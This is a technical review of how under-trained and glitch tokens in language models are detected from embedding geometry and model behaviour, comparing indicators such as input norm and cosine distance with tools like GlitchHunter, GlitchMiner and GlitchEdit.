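| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 0.000000005 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 0.0000003 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0.0000002 | 108 | 5 |

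The numbers of rejections in the fourth column are close to what chance alone would produce. Robinson and colleagues rejected the hypothesis when the p-value was below 0.001, and a test at that level rejects about 0.1 percent of cases even if the hypothesis is always true. They say that their p-values account for multiple testing, in which case the similarity is a coincidence. If the correction was incomplete, most of the listed tokens could be false alarms.

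The main conclusion doesn't depend on most of the rejections, because one irregular point is enough to show that a shape is not a manifold. Even when multiplied by the vocabulary size, the smallest p-value in each model is about 0.01 or less. The evidence is weaker against the looser hypothesis, which was rejected 19 times in GPT-2, three times in Mistral, once in Llemma and never in Pythia.

A rejection can also mean that the neighbourhood bends more sharply than the limit allows. Robinson and colleagues set this limit by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that it is hard to estimate.

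Most of the rejected tokens are not under-trained. GPT-2's list has a few likely BPE leftovers, such as " subsequ" and " perpet", but it also has " Disney", " Palestinian" and " playground", and it does not include " SolidGoldMagikarp" or " TheNitromeFan". Robinson and colleagues suggest that some irregular points come from words with several meanings. They also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will give less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future work.

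A plot of the neighbourhood of "ember" in Mistral, projected onto three principal components, illustrates the irregularities. It shows sharp tips at "ember" and "P", and places where the cloud seems to narrow to a point. However, projection can create such features even when the original shape is smooth. For example, the curve (t, t², t³) is smooth in three dimensions, but dropping the first coordinate gives (t², t³), which has a sharp tip at the origin. The statistical test avoids this problem because it uses distances in the full space.

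A plot of principal components doesn't assume a manifold, so the rejections don't undermine it. They matter more for UMAP, which fits a smooth shape to any data and doesn't indicate when the fit is poor. But for anyone reading a two-dimensional map, the dimensions in the table are a bigger problem than the irregular points. Even the lowest median, 5 for Pythia at large radii, is too high for a plane, so the map would have to separate some neighbours and place some distant tokens close together even if the tokens lay exactly on a manifold.

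## Which embedding measures detect under-trained tokens, and how accurately?

Centroid distances, random directions and principal components compare a token with the whole vocabulary. Land and Bartolo instead compared each token with tokens known to be unused or, in models with a separate input table, measured the length of its vector. They then prompted each model to see whether it could reproduce the tokens that these measures ranked as most likely to be under-trained. The comparison with unused tokens avoids the problem that GPT2-xl posed for centroid distance, because it works wherever training has moved the unused tokens.

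### Filtering and ranking the vocabulary

The first step removes partial UTF-8 tokens and unreachable tokens, which no prompt can test. This leaves 49,575 of 50,280 entries in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo v1.7.

The second step ranks the remaining tokens by an indicator. For an untied model, the indicator is the norm of the token's input embedding:

indicator for token i = ‖e_i‖

A low value may indicate an under-trained token. A token absent from the training data gets no gradient in this table, and weight decay, if the developers applied it, shrinks the token's vector.

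In a tied model, the output side moves every vector, so Land and Bartolo rely on the direction that unused tokens have in common. They take a set R of tokens known to be unused and average their vectors:

u = (1/|R|) × Σ e_j, summed over the tokens j in R

The indicator is the cosine distance from this reference vector:

indicator for token i = 1 − (e_i · u) / (‖e_i‖ ‖u‖)

Suitable reference tokens include numbered placeholders, embedding table rows beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary, and the tokens for bytes 0xF5 to 0xFF.

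Suppose the toy vocabulary from the first section also has two placeholders, with output vectors (1, −2) and (2, −2). Their mean is u = (1.5, −2), with a length of 2.5. For "at", whose vector is (1, −1),

e · u = (1 × 1.5) + (−1 × −2) = 3.5

cosine distance = 1 − 3.5 / (1.414 × 2.5) = 0.01

| Token | Vector | Cosine distance from u | Euclidean distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| at | (1, −1) | 0.01 | 1.12 |
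| cat | (8, 6) | 1.00 | 10.31 |
| hat | (3, 4) | 1.28 | 6.18 |

Both distances pick out "at", though they disagree about the order of the other two.

### Prompting the top 2 percent

The third step tests the 2 percent of tokens with the most suspicious scores, using three prompts that make an ordinary token almost certain to come next. One describes a device that repeats its input and shows about twenty identical examples. Another sets up an assistant that quotes a word before explaining it, then asks what the token means. The last repeats the token several times in a row.

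The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it gives the target token at any point. They count the token as confirmed as under-trained if this probability stays below 1 percent on all three prompts. Reaching 1 percent on any one prompt is enough to clear a token, so the test picks out only severe failures.

### The check against OLMo's training data

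Outsiders can rarely compare such a ranking with real token counts, but OLMo's developers supplied the counts for their model. Land and Bartolo plotted each indicator against the number of times a token appears in the first pass through the training data. All the indicators tracked the counts closely across ten orders of magnitude, so they reflect how often common tokens appear as well as rare ones.

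The researchers also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, and 191 failed. The shortlist of 993 tokens with the lowest input norms contained 175 of these:

recall = 175 / 191 = 92 percent

precision = 175 / 993 = 18 percent

A random selection of 993 tokens would contain about four of the 191. The precision looks poor mainly because the shortlist is long. Even a perfect ranking would have a precision of only 19 percent, with 191 failing tokens among 993 candidates. The tokens with the lowest norms all failed, and the failure rate fell as the norm rose.

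These figures measure how well the norm predicts behaviour, while the plots of token counts measure how well it predicts rarity. Some of the 16 failing tokens outside the shortlist may be well trained but hard to repeat for another reason. The random-direction test's recall of 64 percent and precision of 17 percent can't be compared with these figures, because they are for a different list of tokens in a different model.

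Land and Bartolo's main results list 178 confirmed tokens for OLMo. Their comparison of alternative indicators lists 175 for the input norm and 178 for a centred version of the cosine distance, so they probably used the centred version for OLMo in the main results.

### A shortlist, whatever the model

The 2 percent cut-off is a compromise between finding most of the failing tokens and keeping the number of prompts manageable. It selects the same share of every vocabulary, however many under-trained tokens there are, so the shortlisted tokens still need to be tested. Density plots of the indicators show a second peak near zero for most models, which gives a more natural boundary than a fixed percentage.

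| Model | Embeddings | Tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Tied | 999 | 49 | 5% |
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| GPT-J 6B | Untied | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| Pythia 6.7B | Untied | 993 | 14 | 1% |
| Llama2 7B | Untied | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| Llama2 70B | Untied | 639 | 32 | 5% |
| Llama3 8B | Untied | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Command R | Tied | 5,012 | 306 | 6% |
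| Command R+ | Tied | 5,012 | 75 | 1% |
| Gemma 2B | Tied | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Gemma 7B | Tied | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Untied | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

In Pythia, the shortlist has about seventy times as many tokens as were confirmed, so extending it would probably add little. In Gemma 2B and Qwen1.5 32B, most shortlisted tokens fail the prompts, so there are very likely more under-trained tokens just beyond the cut-off. The counts for these two models are better read as minimums.

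GPT-J has three times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL, although both use the same tokenizer. Part of this gap may be due to the indicators, which were based on input norms for one model and cosine distances for the other. The mismatch between GPT-J's training text and the tokenizer it took from GPT-2 is probably also a cause.

Model size has no consistent effect on the number of confirmed under-trained tokens. Gemma 2B has four times as many as Gemma 7B, and Command R has four times as many as the larger Command R+. In the GPT-2 and Llama2 families, the larger model has more. The counts depend on both the training data and the model's ability to copy unfamiliar strings, and the prompts can't separate these two effects.

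### Removing what all the vectors share

Land and Bartolo noticed that the rows of Gemma's embedding table are very similar to one another. A component shared by every output vector doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it does affect cosine distances, because vectors with a large common part all point in roughly the same direction. The researchers therefore tried two corrections before computing the distances. One subtracts the centroid from every vector. The other removes each vector's component along the first principal component v:

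corrected vector = e_i − (v · e_i) × v

The five tokens in the toy vocabulary have their centroid at (3, 1). Subtracting it raises the cosine distance of "cat" from 1.00 to 1.95 and that of "hat" from 1.28 to 1.89, but that of "at" only from 0.01 to 0.05, so the gap between "at" and the other two widens. Euclidean distance needs no correction because centring doesn't change it.

The table shows how many tokens failed the prompts when each measure chose the shortlist.

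| Model | Cosine | Cosine, centred | Cosine, first component removed | Euclidean | Input norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | – |
| Command R | 306 | 302 | 301 | 309 | – |
| Command R+ | 75 | 79 | 74 | 83 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 3,310 | 2,889 | 3,052 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 800 | 802 | 797 | 800 | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63 | 54 | 63 | 60 | 53 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 177 | 178 | 177 | 179 | 175 |

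Neither centring nor removing the first component consistently improves detection, so Land and Bartolo kept the plain cosine distance. Centring helped most in Gemma 2B, where it found 149 more tokens, but it lost nine in Mistral. Removing the first component lost 272 tokens in Gemma 2B. This might be because that component partly separates rare tokens from common ones, as it does in the output tables that Liu and colleagues studied.

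In both untied models, the input norm detected slightly fewer failing tokens than the plain cosine distance, but it requires no reference tokens.

### Where the measures fail

The cosine indicator needs at least a few tokens that are certain to be unused. If a tied model has no placeholders, spare rows or impossible bytes, someone has to choose the reference tokens by hand, and a poor choice would distort the whole ranking.

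Developers can avoid this by adding such tokens themselves. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for Indian languages, added a small set of dummy tokens to tied models with about a billion parameters and kept them out of the training data. It then treated the tokens nearest to the dummies' mean vector as potential glitch tokens. Chizhov and colleagues also used tokens that never occur in training as references when they compared tokenizers for code, then applied the same 2 percent shortlist and 1 percent threshold. Absent tokens are a useful reference because their output vectors share a common movement during training. Chizhov and colleagues instead give the reason that the embeddings of such tokens do not change, which is true only of an untied input table without weight decay.

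The norm is a poor substitute for cosine distance in a tied model. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) examined a model for which Land and Bartolo's tool had used cosine distance. The shortest tenth of the model's vectors contained 50 of the 97 tokens that the tool had confirmed by prompting, about five times as many as expected by chance. But testing that whole tenth would take five times as many prompts as testing a 2 percent shortlist and would still miss nearly half of the confirmed tokens.

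In GPT-2, the same paper found a correlation of −0.46 between norm and token count, so the shortest vectors belong to frequent tokens. The correlation was also negative (−0.29) in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent model with public weights, but positive, as expected, in seven other embedding tables. For models like these two, ranking tokens from shortest vector to longest would not put the under-trained ones first.

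Weight decay affects the input norm even in untied models. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use output-based indicators for it. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to weights used in the current batch, so the vectors of absent tokens don't shrink to zero. These vectors are still short enough compared with the others for ranking by input norm to work.

Adding tokens to a trained model's vocabulary can cause a related problem. Developers built Rakuten 7B by adding Japanese tokens to Mistral's vocabulary and continuing the model's training. The added tokens form a separate cluster in the indicator plots, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the original tokens.

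The input norm correctly identifies control tokens that appear only in inputs, such as a start-of-text marker, as trained. An output-based indicator can wrongly flag them as under-trained, and testing them with prompts will usually give the same wrong result. Land and Bartolo consider the input norm more reliable than their own prompts for these tokens.

The prompts can also wrongly flag a token when a model strongly favours one language and keeps translating the token instead of repeating it. They can miss a problematic token if it passes the 1 percent threshold on one of the very repetitive prompts but still causes problems in normal use.

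Partial UTF-8 tokens get an indicator score but are never tested with a prompt, so their ranking by that score is the only evidence that they are under-trained. The single-byte tokens among them allow a partial check, because the UTF-8 standard determines which byte values valid text can contain. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examined the 128 high bytes, from 0x80 to 0xFF, in four recent models. In each model, the 13 values that cannot occur in valid text were the only high bytes with an input norm below half the median for ordinary tokens. This threshold therefore had perfect precision and recall, but only for detecting tokens with no training at all. Partial tokens that appeared a few times in training are harder to separate.

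Tokens for some bytes that can occur in text may also go unused. Land and Bartolo point out that if the vocabulary has a token for every common character that starts with a given byte, the tokenizer rarely uses the token for that byte alone. This often happens with 0xC2 and 0xC3, which begin most accented Western European letters.

### Norms in recent open-weight models

The byte study also measured how the input norm varies with token frequency in Qwen3.8-27B. The median norm was 0.78 for tokens with a frequency of about one in 180 million. It rose steadily to 1.11 at about one in 5,600, then fell to 1.05 for the most common tokens. The rank correlation between norm and frequency was 0.68 over all ordinary tokens.

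The decline in input vector length among the most common tokens is too small to make them look untrained, so searching this model for short input vectors should not confuse common tokens with rare ones, the way the random-direction test did in GPT-J. The norms of the output vectors were uncorrelated with frequency, so their length alone would be almost no help in detecting under-trained tokens.

The shortest vectors in an embedding table can include rows that were never meant for text, such as the 128 all-zero rows in GLM-4.7. According to *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, the most extreme rows in the shortest tenth were never trained, but the rest, at least in Pythia, are better described as less trained.

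*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes a group of about 936 very short vectors in gpt-oss, with norms centred on about 2, that makes up roughly 0.5 percent of the vocabulary. All but one of these tokens are reserved symbols or single bytes. The exception, entry 20,373, is a five-byte sequence that isn't valid text in any one encoding. Its first two bytes form a Chinese character in the older GBK encoding and the other three form one in UTF-8, which together would read "border gate". A tokenizer trained on badly converted web pages could easily pick up such a sequence, and a model trained on cleaner text would never see it.

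Among tokens with non-English characters, the longest vectors in the same table belonged to phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, and to strings in Abkhaz, Thai and other languages that are scarce online. This was surprising because, if a higher input norm indicates more training, these tokens should be among the best trained in the vocabulary.

The study tested whether several OpenAI models knew the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms by asking each model four times to translate each token and name its language. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly. The OpenAI models consistently recognised some tokens but failed on many others. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.448 with the number of GitHub search results for each token, which suggests that rarity explains at least part of the failure.

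A search for short vectors in gpt-oss would thus find the tokens that were never trained but miss many that appeared a few times. The study does not explain why the vectors of these rare tokens are so long. It found that they lie far from the centroid and tend to point in similar directions, so measuring cosine distance from a few known examples might find the rest. One reader objected that many factors affect a vector's norm, and that explaining the short vectors by weight decay assumes untied embeddings and decay on the embedding table, neither of which the study had confirmed.

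### Models without public weights

None of these indicators can be computed without a model's weights, but the tokenizers of closed models are often public. Land and Bartolo took under-trained tokens from open models and tested them on closed models with the same tokenizer. They asked each model to reformat a Python list of "passwords" without changing any of them. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed on many of the strings.

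Anthropic's Claude 2 had an available tokenizer but no related open model, so "Fishing for Magikarp" looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" in "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to have a different tokenizer. Only a few strings were tried on each model, so the method can show that problem tokens exist but not how many there are.

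### GlitchHunter: testing clusters

Later detectors look for glitch tokens, so their accuracy figures measure how well they predict misbehaviour. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) observes that these tokens cluster in the embedding space and introduces GlitchHunter, which uses this clustering to find them. GlitchHunter links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting graph into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, and prompts the model with a 5 percent sample from each cluster. It keeps the clusters whose sample contains a glitch token, rebuilds the graph from them, and repeats the process until no more clusters drop out.

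The results below are averages over eight models.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random half of the vocabulary | 3.2% | 39.3% |
| Random half, minus common English words | 7.3% | 30.5% |
| k-means cluster nearest the centre | 30.1% | 24.4% |
| GlitchHunter | 99.4% | 63.2% |

GlitchHunter took about 83 minutes per model on average, compared with 365 minutes for prompting with every token. (The paper's own average is ten minutes lower than its figures for the individual models imply.)

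The k-means baseline in effect tests whether glitch tokens lie near the centroid, and the cluster nearest the centre contains far more of them than a random sample. This holds even for GPT2-xl, where that cluster had a precision of 24 percent and a recall of 41 percent, although Rumbelow and Watkins had found that model's weird tokens far from the centroid. The two studies used different lists of tokens, and Li et al. may have meant the origin by "centre".

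The random baseline's recall is hard to accept. A random half of the vocabulary should contain half of the glitch tokens, yet the reported recall is close to 39 percent in every model. Some tokens on the reference list must have been missing from the pool that the baseline drew from, or the two tests must have differed. GlitchHunter's precision is also suspiciously high, at 100 percent in seven of the eight models. The published algorithm keeps whole clusters after sampling a twentieth of their members, so perfect precision would require the clusters it keeps to contain no ordinary tokens.

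The reference list also contains tokens that can't be rare. In three collections of chat and instruction data, the tokens that Li et al. classed as glitches made up more than 2 percent of the text on average. They include "wurden" and "marzo", which are ordinary words in German and Italian. Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat use the same tokenizer but shared only about a third of their glitch tokens. Lists of under-trained tokens should overlap much more between two models of the same family.

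### GlitchProber and GlitchMiner: watching the model

*GlitchProber* (2024) detects glitch tokens from a model's internal activity instead of its embedding table. It records activity in the attention and feed-forward layers as the model processes a sample of tokens. It reduces these measurements with principal component analysis, then uses a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate glitch tokens from normal ones. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods in 40 percent less time. But the classifier needs labelled examples from the same model, so someone must first find some glitch tokens by other means.

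GlitchMiner needs no labels. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, ask the model to repeat a token and measure how uncertain it is about what comes next. Their measure is entropy:

H(t) = −Σ P(v) × log P(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and P(v) is its probability. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.06 if the model gives one token 99 percent and another 1 percent, and 4.6 if it spreads its probability evenly over a hundred tokens. In all the models they tested, glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal ones.

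Computing the entropy for a whole vocabulary would take as long as testing every token, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It calculates the exact entropy and its gradient at one token, t₀, then extends them in a straight line to that token's 32 nearest neighbours:

estimated H(t) = H(t₀) + gradient · (e_t − e_t₀)

It tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates and moves to the one with the highest actual entropy. Restricting the search to neighbours matters because a straight-line estimate gets worse with distance. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed this restriction.

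The GlitchMiner paper compared its method with GlitchHunter and with Magikarp, the published tool that ranks tokens by Land and Bartolo's indicators. Each method produced an ordered list of tokens, and its score was the number of true glitch tokens among the first 1,000 or 2,000. A token counted as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it with three different prompts.

| Model | Tokens proposed | GlitchHunter | Magikarp | GlitchMiner |
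|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1,000 | 61 | 100 | 319 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 1,000 | 6 | 110 | 219 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 25 | 664 | 568 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 75 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 29 | 623 | 775 |
| Average of ten models | 1,000 | 40.9 | 553.9 | 612.0 |
| Average of ten models | 2,000 | 93.0 | 885.6 | 980.1 |

GlitchMiner's lead over Magikarp is about 10 percent. At 1,000 tokens, more than half of that lead comes from Llama-2 and Mistral v0.3, which have small vocabularies with few severely under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 such tokens in the base version of Llama2 7B, so the model probably handles most of the 319 glitch tokens that GlitchMiner found in the chat version badly for other reasons. The comparison shows that a method guided by the model's behaviour is better at predicting that behaviour, but not that GlitchMiner is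 better at finding rare tokens. Magikarp's ranking can also be computed from the weights alone.

Entropy can also miss under-trained tokens, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer. ChatGPT's tendency to answer "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" suggests this kind of error. A search for high uncertainty could miss such a token, and GlitchMiner would then find it only if it were near tokens with higher entropy.

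GlitchHunter did far worse in Wu et al.'s evaluation than in the original one by Li et al., who reported that it found 1,494 glitch tokens in Llama2-7B-chat with no false positives. Wu et al. counted only 61 glitch tokens among its first 1,000 proposals for the same model. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain about 70, since about 7 percent of the vocabulary consists of glitch tokens by Li et al.'s count. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap but hardly all of it.

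### Testing every token

Running a language model now takes little enough compute that researchers can skip the ranking and test the whole vocabulary. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a set of repetition, spelling and character-counting tests. The GlitchPatch study later ran these tests on ten models. The number of glitch tokens depends heavily on which of the three tests are included.

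| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 3,058 | 4,400 | 6,240 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 16,579 | 22,026 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 17,026 | 20,444 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 29,560 | 36,045 |

Testing every token avoids missing glitch tokens that a shortlist would leave out, but the resulting list is less useful as evidence of rarity. Tang and colleagues require the model to copy a token exactly, whereas Land and Bartolo require only that the token's probability reach 1 percent at some point. Llama-3.1-8B fails the exact-copy test on 11,733 tokens. In Llama3 8B, an earlier model with a vocabulary of the same size, Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens. They tested only the 2,540 most suspicious tokens, so their count could not have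 come near 11,733, but 1,984 of those tokens passed the 1 percent test. Most of the 11,733 failures are therefore likely to be tokens that the model has learned well enough to predict but not well enough to copy exactly.

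## Does a token's position explain how the model behaves with it?

In OLMo, the tokens with the shortest input vectors were rare in the training data, and the model failed to reproduce them. The short vectors may not have caused the failures, because the later layers were also trained on few examples of these tokens.

In one sense, a token's position must explain the model's behaviour, because after training the layers receive nothing about an input token except its vector. If someone swapped the vectors of " river" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" in the input and output embedding tables, along with any output biases, the model would treat each token exactly as it used to treat the other. It remains unclear whether a summary of the position, such as the norm or the distance from the centroid, captures the part that determines behaviour.

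### Rare, oddly placed or badly handled

Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both models have this token. They prompted GPT-2 only with its most suspicious 2 percent of tokens, so either the token was not among them or GPT-2 passed one of the prompts. The two models were also trained on different text, and the string may have been rarer in one than in the other.

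OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, gives a rough idea of how often such tokens occurred. The post *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* describes a search of OpenWebText for every token in the vocabulary, which traced all the glitch tokens of unknown origin except two strings of question marks and hyphens. The same researcher found the glitch token " practition" only 13 times, mostly in misspellings and in words such as "practitioning". A token can therefore behave abnormally even if it appears in the training data.

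The 241 "merely confused" tokens, such as "bsite", are a milder case. Usually, either ChatGPT or the GPT-3 model could reproduce them, but not both. They are probably rare, but a model that completes such a fragment has evidently linked it to the right word.

A token's position also varies independently of how the model behaves with it. The weird tokens tend to be near the centroid in GPT2-small but far from it in GPT2-xl, and some rare tokens in gpt-oss have unusually long vectors.

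### The three-shot repetition test

Rumbelow and Watkins tried their "Repeat the string" prompts on GPT-2 and GPT-J, but these models almost never repeated an anomalous token, which was unsurprising because neither had been trained to follow instructions. They therefore switched to a three-shot prompt, which shows the model three worked examples before the string to be repeated. The examples included capitalised and lower-case strings, letters and digits, and strings with and without a leading space.

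They ran this prompt on 85 anomalous tokens in three models. For comparison, they also ran it on 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. All three models did noticeably worse on the anomalous tokens, but the drop was considerably smaller in GPT2-xl.

| Model | Relative size | Training text | Embeddings | Where the weird tokens tend to be | Drop on anomalous tokens |
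|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | Smallest | OpenAI's web pages | Tied | Near the centroid | Larger |
| GPT2-xl | Middle | OpenAI's web pages | Tied | Far from the centroid | Smaller |
| GPT-J | Largest | A different collection | Untied | Near the centroid | Larger |

The nonsense strings are a useful control because a tokenizer normally splits them into several familiar tokens. If a model can copy these strings but not the anomalous tokens, its problem is with those particular tokens rather than with copying unfamiliar strings in general.

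Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat. The last two columns fit this idea, but three models are too few to rule out other explanations. GPT2-xl may do better than GPT2-small because it is larger. It also does better than GPT-J, which size can't explain but training text can, since Land and Bartolo confirmed three times as many under-trained tokens in GPT-J.

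One reader pointed out that GPT-J's embeddings are untied, so each token has separate input and output vectors. In a tied model, a final state that still resembles a token's input vector tends to give that token a higher score. An untied model has to learn the link between the two vectors from training examples, and a rare token appears in few of them.

A better test would compare tokens within one model, so that model size, training text and weight tying stay the same. Rumbelow and Watkins planned to look at the correlation between a token's position and the model's behavior with it. Even within one model, the tokens nearest the centroid might also be the rarest, so the comparison would need each token's count in the training text.

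### Definitions of vectors that are not tokens

A more direct approach is to give a model vectors that belong to no token. A forum user named Hoagy proposed this in *nokens a potential method of investigating glitch tokens*, reasoning that glitch tokens are in effect random vectors with unpredictable consequences. For *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins drew 100 random points at each of 112 distances from GPT-J's centroid, ranging from 0.018 to about 22,000, and wrote each point into the embedding table as if it were a token. He then had GPT-J complete a sentence beginning with "A typical definition of" and the artificial token.

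The table also shows the angle between such a vector and the centroid's vector. The centroid's vector has a length of 1.718, and a random displacement is almost perpendicular to it, so the tangent of the angle is the displaced vector's distance from the centroid divided by 1.718.

| Distance from centroid | Angle from centroid's vector | Common definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
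| 0.5 | 16° | Members of groups and organisations |
| 1 | 30° | Groups, authority, states of being, being able to do something |
| 2 to 200 | 49° to 89.5° | Many small things, often round, flat or pointed |
| Above 500 | Above 89.8° | Members of a group with a shared characteristic |

The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, well outside where the real tokens lie. When Watkins instead sampled points at fixed distances from the origin, he found no such layers.

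The angles partly support the objection that layer normalisation makes raw distance misleading. Distances from 10 to 22,000 all correspond to angles within the last 10 degrees, so the angle hardly changes over most of Watkins's scale.

Length still seems to matter, because the definitions change between distances of 50 and 500 even though the angle changes by less than 2 degrees. Normalisation affects only the input to each layer. The vector passes on at full length, and each layer adds its output to it. If the vector is 500 units long, these additions may barely turn it, so the last layer receives almost the same direction as the first. If the vector is short, the additions soon determine most of its direction.

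The range of distances tested is a more serious problem. Real tokens lie no more than about 1.3 from the centroid, so roughly two thirds of the distances tested are beyond anything GPT-J processed in training. Results at those distances reflect how the network extrapolates and may have little to do with glitch tokens.

In a later experiment, Watkins drew 1,000 random points at distances between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, where most real tokens lie. Of GPT-J's definitions for these points, 63 percent were about membership, and three other vague themes brought the total to 94 percent. Only eight definitions fell outside the themes he already knew. GPT-J correctly defines many real words in the same band, so a typical distance from the centroid is not enough to make the model behave normally.

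### Moving real words

Watkins also moved the embeddings of ten words that GPT-J could define, including " trumpet", " thief" and " DNA", by adding random vectors up to 4.6 units long. Traces of the original definitions survived even the largest displacements. He then rescaled the displaced embeddings to their original distances from the centroid. After this rescaling, almost nothing remained of a definition once the embedding was more than about 1 unit from where it had started.

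Restoring the usual distance therefore did more harm than leaving the vector far outside the cloud, perhaps because rescaling shrinks the token's own offset from the centroid. The original vector is the centroid plus this offset, which is about 1 unit long. Adding 4.6 units of noise leaves both parts intact. Rescaling then divides the offset and the noise by about 4.7, which reduces the offset to about a fifth of its length but leaves the centroid's part unchanged. GPT-J's answer seems to depend on how large the offset is relative to the rest of the vector.

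This gives Rumbelow and Watkins's suggestion some support for the tokens closest to the centroid. When Watkins moved his artificial vectors by 0.1 units, GPT-J usually gave exactly the same definition. Two tokens that are each 0.06 from the centroid, in unrelated directions, are only about 0.085 apart. GPT-J may not distinguish them well enough to repeat the right one, although a test of definitions can't establish this. The explanation also doesn't cover weird tokens at ordinary distances from the centroid.

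### Patterns in the answers

Another objection was that anyone who reads thousands of odd definitions will find patterns in them. Watkins chose his themes after inspecting the outputs, then counted them by searching for lists of keywords. The list for royalty includes "king". If the search also matched parts of words, as the spaces around " sin " in another list suggest, it counted every definition containing "making" as a reference to royalty. The group theme is too common to result from this kind of error, but the evidence for the rarer themes is weaker. Watkins acknowledged the danger and published his raw outputs, so others can check them.

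The wording of the prompt also has a large effect. When "According to the dictionary" replaced "A typical definition", about 90 percent of the answers at a distance of 0.1 were "'to be' or 'to become'". GPT-J therefore does not associate the centre of the cloud with the meaning "group member".

Watkins asked GPT-J for a typical definition of an empty pair of quotation marks, without using an artificial vector, and got "A person who is a member of a group." Someone with access to the base version of GPT-4 told him that it gave the same answer. Watkins took this as evidence against the layer normalisation account. The result fits better with the idea that a model gives a default answer when the prompt contains no usable information about the word. A vector near the centroid could produce that default because it carries little information, whatever part normalisation plays.

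### Changing one vector, or leaving it alone

To show that closeness to the centroid causes a failure, an experimenter would have to move one token's embedding and hold everything else fixed. They could move one of GPT-J's innermost tokens directly away from the centroid, to a distance of 1, and test whether the model can now repeat it. They could also move an ordinary token inwards and test whether the model can still repeat it. As a control, they would move each embedding the same distance in a random direction, since any change might fix some failures by luck. No such experiment seems to have been published.

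The closest thing to it is GlitchEdit, a repair method that Tang and colleagues presented in August 2026. It mixes a failing token's vector with the vectors of one to ten normal neighbours and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In their later work on GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues compared GlitchEdit with three other repairs on ten models.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed |
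|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activity in later layers | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's vector | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | Weights added to later layers | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | Which tokens represent the string | 85.1% |

For more than half of the failing tokens, a different vector in the same network was enough to produce correct behaviour. This is good evidence that the original vectors contributed to the failures, but much weaker evidence about the role of the centroid. A weighted average of several vectors can't be farther from the centroid than the farthest of them, and is usually closer than they are on average. Many of the successful edits therefore probably moved a token towards the centroid, whereas the centroid hypothesis implies that moving it away should help.

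Three features of GlitchEdit limit the conclusion. It tries different mixtures and keeps one based on how the model behaves, so some repairs may be due to chance. In a model with tied embeddings, the edit also changes the vector that scores the token as an output. The glitch tokens include those the model mishandles only when spelling or counting, so many of the repaired tokens may never have been under-trained.

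*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) shows that a model's behaviour with a token can also change while the token's vector stays the same. It adds small trainable branches to the later layers of several models. The branches add less than 0.1 percent to a model's parameter count and switch on only when the input includes a known glitch token. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 4,743 of 31,771 tokens had failed a repetition test. Across all the models, the branches repaired 86.9 percent of such tokens on average. Tang and colleagues' lower figure comes from other models and a broader set of tasks.

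Fan and colleagues trained the branches on the glitch tokens, paired with the correct answers, so the branches may have memorised the output for each one. This is possible only if the tokens' vectors were still distinguishable inside the network. For most of these tokens, the vector evidently contains enough information to identify the token, but the original layers do not use it properly. Whether a position is "bad" therefore depends on the layers that process the vector.

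In 2023, a reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's posts found a natural version of GlitchPatch's substitution. When asked to repeat 'rawdownload', ChatGPT answered "LL" if the prompt put the string in quotation marks, but repeated it correctly if it didn't. The quoted string was a single token, whereas without the quotation marks the preceding space made the tokenizer split it into " raw" and "download".

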